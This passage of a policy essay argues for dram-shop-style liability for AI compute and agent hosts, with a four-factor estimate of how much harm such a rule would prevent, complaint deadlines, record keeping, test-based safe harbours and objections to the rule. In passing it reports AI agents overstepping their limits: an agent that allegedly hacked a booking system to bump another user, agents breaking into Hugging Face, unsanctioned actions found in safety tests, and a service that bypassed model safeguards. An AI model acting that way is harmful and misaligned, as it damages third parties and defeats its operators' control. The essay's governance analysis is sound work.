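- **H** is the share of all harm by agents that passes through hosts the rule covers and courts can reach.
- **S** is the share of that harm that comes after a sign the host could see, with enough time to act.
- **R** is the share of those cases in which the host stops the agent because of the rule. Cases in which it would have acted anyway do not count.
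- **N** is the share of the stopped harm that does not simply happen through another host or machine.

Every input in the table is an assumption. The last column shows the result when one input goes from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Assumed input | Low | Middle | High | Harm prevented, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H: passes through liable hosts | 40% | 60% | 80% | 1.7% to 3.3% |
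| S: visible signs in time | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| R: refused because of the rule | 10% | 25% | 40% | 1.0% to 4.0% |
| N: not displaced | 30% | 55% | 80% | 1.4% to 3.6% |
| **All four together** | **0.1%** | **2.5%** | **12.8%** | |

The low case is 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.12%, and the high case is about a hundred times larger. Each case requires all four inputs to be off in the same direction, so a result between them is more likely. The middle figure of 2.5% is an illustration, not an estimate based on separate data.

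Visible warning signs matter most because their plausible range is the widest. A false police tip submitted in one step gives no earlier warning, but OpenAI had warnings for weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule's effect on refusals matters second most. Lawmakers can influence both by making complaints easier to send and claims easier to prove.

The malware experiment suggests an upper limit for R. About 38% of infected websites were still infected 16 days after a detailed notice. If hosts treat complaints about agents the same way, they already act on about 62% of them, so a perfectly effective rule could add only the remaining 38%.

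H depends partly on how many attackers run open models instead of commercial ones. Some underground services that claim to have their own models still depend on commercial ones. Google Cloud found that one of them, Xanthorox, relied partly on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed, so its traffic still passed through companies that a court could reach.

The formula leaves out two effects of liability. Hosts may take precautions other than refusal, such as safer default settings, much as bars that feared lawsuits wrote down their procedures. Hosts may also stop harmless agents, and that loss has to be weighed against the harm prevented.

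### How the estimate changes with the route to harm

When an agent acts against its operator's wishes, there is almost no displacement, because the operator has no reason to move the agent to another host. Most such agents probably also run on ordinary commercial hosts. But the lack of warning limits what the rule can do. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class. A host that needed a complaint before acting could not have prevented this.

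Venue-style liability could have prevented a second or third attempt. Unwanted behavior recurs. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by two leading models in its own tests, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The rule should therefore work well against slow or repeated harm but do almost nothing against harm done in one step.

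An operator who intends harm worsens all four inputs. He can choose a host outside the courts' reach, disguise the agent's work, and move when a host refuses him. Inference providers already ban such customers when they catch them, so liability adds fewer refusals. If he runs an open model on his own computer, H is zero and the rule prevents none of the harm.

If the operator has forgotten about the agent, nobody will move it to another host, and complaints can keep arriving for as long as it runs. The rule would probably prevent the largest share of harm in these cases, but there may be few of them. An operator who is unreachable because he gave a false name is more likely to be a criminal who will open another account.

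The rule would therefore prevent the most total harm where businesses run agents that repeatedly go wrong, provided that such agents cause much of the overall harm. Nobody has the data to confirm that they do. If criminals cause most of the harm, the low case is closer to the truth.

### What should count as an obvious sign

For a compute provider, the equivalent of a visibly drunk customer should be a report that staff can check. It should give the account or network address, the times, what the agent did, and an extract from the victim's records. This detail matters because malware notices with little detail worked no better than no notice. Neither general knowledge that agents sometimes hack nor heavy processor use should count.

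Inference providers and agent platforms should also be liable for alerts from their own monitoring once a staff member has confirmed them. Making hosts liable for every unconfirmed alert would discourage them from monitoring. But if only confirmed knowledge counted, a host could avoid liability by employing nobody to check alerts. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) raises the problem of companies designing systems "to keep blinders on". A partial solution is to treat a specific report as known once it reaches the host's published address, whether or not anybody reads it. Under that rule, the clinic's complaint on Tuesday would have counted as knowledge.

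The host would also need a short deadline. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and enforcement may not work against agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. A deadline of a few hours is realistic only if the first step is a temporary pause. Heim and colleagues note that a compute provider can turn off the suspicious workload or reduce the customer's computing power, which is less drastic than closing the account.

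### Records that show what the host knew

Barrie Myers lost his case against the Dallas restaurant because nobody could prove how drunk its customer had looked. An AI host can keep better evidence than a bartender's memory by recording who rented each machine or account and when, which complaints arrived, and what staff did about them. If those records were missing, a court could presume that the host had received and ignored the complaint, much as New Mexico presumes overservice from a high blood alcohol level.

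Records also have to connect an agent with a person. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes swarms in which one agent starts 17 copies of itself and hands work to models from other companies, so a victim may not know whose agent caused the harm. It compares the identification needed to banks' know-your-customer checks. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes logs detailed enough to reconstruct when a long-running agent drifted from its instructions. An agent platform could keep such logs if it stored them where the agent cannot alter them, but a compute provider usually could not keep them.

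Victims will not always need a full technical account to prove fault. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court could infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light without examining its software. A court could similarly infer that a host was at fault if its server was still attacking a clinic two days after a detailed complaint.

### A safe harbour based on tests

Unlike the Texas training defence, a safe harbour for AI hosts should depend on whether they stop agents in practice.

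Repeated tests can track a lasting improvement, as they did at licensed premises in Stockholm. *Long-term effects of an alcohol prevention program at licensed premises* (Elgán, Andréasson and Gripenberg, 2024) reports that staff refused to serve actors playing drunk customers in 76.7% of attempts in 2016, compared with 70% in 2001. The last round covered 146 randomly chosen venues, which had no warning. The city's yearly inspections rose from about 1,600 in 1997 to more than 4,000 in 2016. The study has no comparison city, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

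Independent testers could check AI hosts by opening ordinary accounts and running mock agents against decoy websites they own. One agent might guess passwords for a fake booking system. The testers would then send a detailed complaint from the decoy's address and time the response. Because a host could pass this test by shutting down every agent, the testers should also run harmless agents that look suspicious, such as an authorized security test, and count how often the host wrongly shuts them down.

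Ten tests are too few to separate a careful host from a mediocre one. A host that passes nine of ten has a true pass rate of about 60% to 98%, allowing for chance. If it passes 90 of 100, the range is roughly 83% to 94%. Small hosts would need tests spread over several years to accumulate enough.

Hosts might also learn to recognize the tests. Stockholm's researchers filmed the actors' training sessions to help them portray the same level of drunkenness each time, but software would easily detect a fixed script. Testers would have to vary the agents while keeping the difficulty similar, which would make results from different years harder to compare.

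### Insurance priced on conduct

Test results could give insurers the information that South Carolina's insurers lacked. Suppose, with invented figures, that two hosts each receive 200 specific reports a year. The first misses the deadline on 10 of them and the second on 80. If each missed deadline has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $5 million claim, the expected claims are $50,000 a year for the first host and $400,000 for the second. Premiums that reflected this difference would give the second host good reason to hire more abuse staff.

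There is little evidence for such pricing. Rammohan and colleagues found no research on whether insurance weakens the deterrent effect of dram shop liability. The survey that linked insurance discounts to better procedures in bars could not show whether the discounts led to the procedures or the procedures led to the discounts. South Carolina's experience suggests that legislators should wait until insurers offer such policies before making them compulsory.

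### Surveillance of customers

A host that fears lawsuits may read more of its customers' data than it needs to. Hospitals and law firms rent servers partly because the provider does not inspect their data. Critics have already objected that proposals to make cloud providers verify their customers conflict with privacy rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*.

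A rule triggered by a specific complaint largely answers this objection for compute providers, because they do not have to inspect anything beforehand. They can keep billing and connection records, and preserve more only after a complaint. This answer is weaker for inference providers and agent platforms. If alerts from their own monitoring can create liability, lawmakers must decide how much monitoring to expect, and customers will lose some privacy whatever they decide.

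### The loss of small hosts

Keeping staff available to check complaints at any hour costs a host much more than the checking itself. A host that received 20 reports a month and spent half an hour on each would need ten hours of staff time a month. Because a week has 168 hours, it would need at least four full-time employees to keep someone always on duty. A large cloud company would hardly notice the expense, but a firm with six employees could not afford it.

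Small hosts could share a duty desk, or let software pause an agent until staff arrive. Lawmakers could also limit each host's liability to its own share of the damages. These measures would help, but some small hosts would probably still close, as bars did in South Carolina, or sell to larger ones. That would hurt customers by leaving them with fewer suppliers.

### Refusal of harmless agents

This objection is the hardest to answer, because dangerous agents are probably rare. Suppose a host has a million accounts, of which 100 run dangerous agents. An automatic monitor that flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the others would produce 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. A host that suspended every flagged account would cut off about 111 harmless customers for each dangerous one.

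Companies already refuse agents as a class. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a platform could not refuse an agent merely because it is automated, provided the agent meets standards for authorization, security and record-keeping. The proposal concerns websites where users hold accounts, but a similar protection could keep AI hosts from dropping every customer with an unfamiliar agent.

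Tying liability to specific complaints also reduces mistakes, because a victim's report is much better evidence than an automatic flag. But competitors and cranks can abuse the complaint process, as the many doubtful copyright notices show. Customers should therefore have a quick way to answer complaints, and people who knowingly send false ones should pay for the interruption they cause.

### Flight to foreign hosts and private machines

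A strict rule in one country could send customers to another. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several providers or countries. Open models also reduce the need for a commercial inference provider. In June 2026, an official at the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Denying an attacker the best commercial model may therefore only delay the attack until an open model catches up.

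This is a strong argument against expecting the rule to reduce much of the harm from criminals. It is weaker for ordinary businesses, which are unlikely to move abroad just because a host might pause an agent that is attacking a clinic. A delay can also help if it gives victims time to repair their systems. But as open models improve and cheaper hardware can run them, H will probably fall, and so will the rule's benefit.

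### Liability or direct regulation

A government could instead order hosts to respond to complaints and fine those that do not. The US Take It Down Act already requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report (Axios). A similar rule could set a deadline for hosts to act on valid reports about AI agents, though 48 hours would be too long for an agent that is breaking into computers.

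An inspector could act against a host, as with a bar, before anyone is hurt, even if the host could not pay damages. Deterrence depends on how certain, swift and severe the penalty is, as Rammohan and colleagues explain, and lawsuits are strong only on severity.

But regulation does little if officials rarely enforce it, as with the laws against overservice. Victims have a reason to sue even when officials have other priorities. Courts can also deal with behavior that no regulation anticipated. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan calls current advance regulation of the leading AI models "anemic", which leaves much of the job of preventing harm to the courts for now.

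Regulation and liability can be used together. A regulator could require every host to publish an abuse address, keep basic records and accept mock agents, since it can check all of these without waiting for an injury. Liability could apply to a host that receives a specific report about an agent and keeps it running. If lawmakers could adopt only one, regulation would suit small compute providers better, because they may be unable to pay a judgment. Liability would suit large agent platforms better, because they can pay and they know more than an inspector about what their agents are doing.
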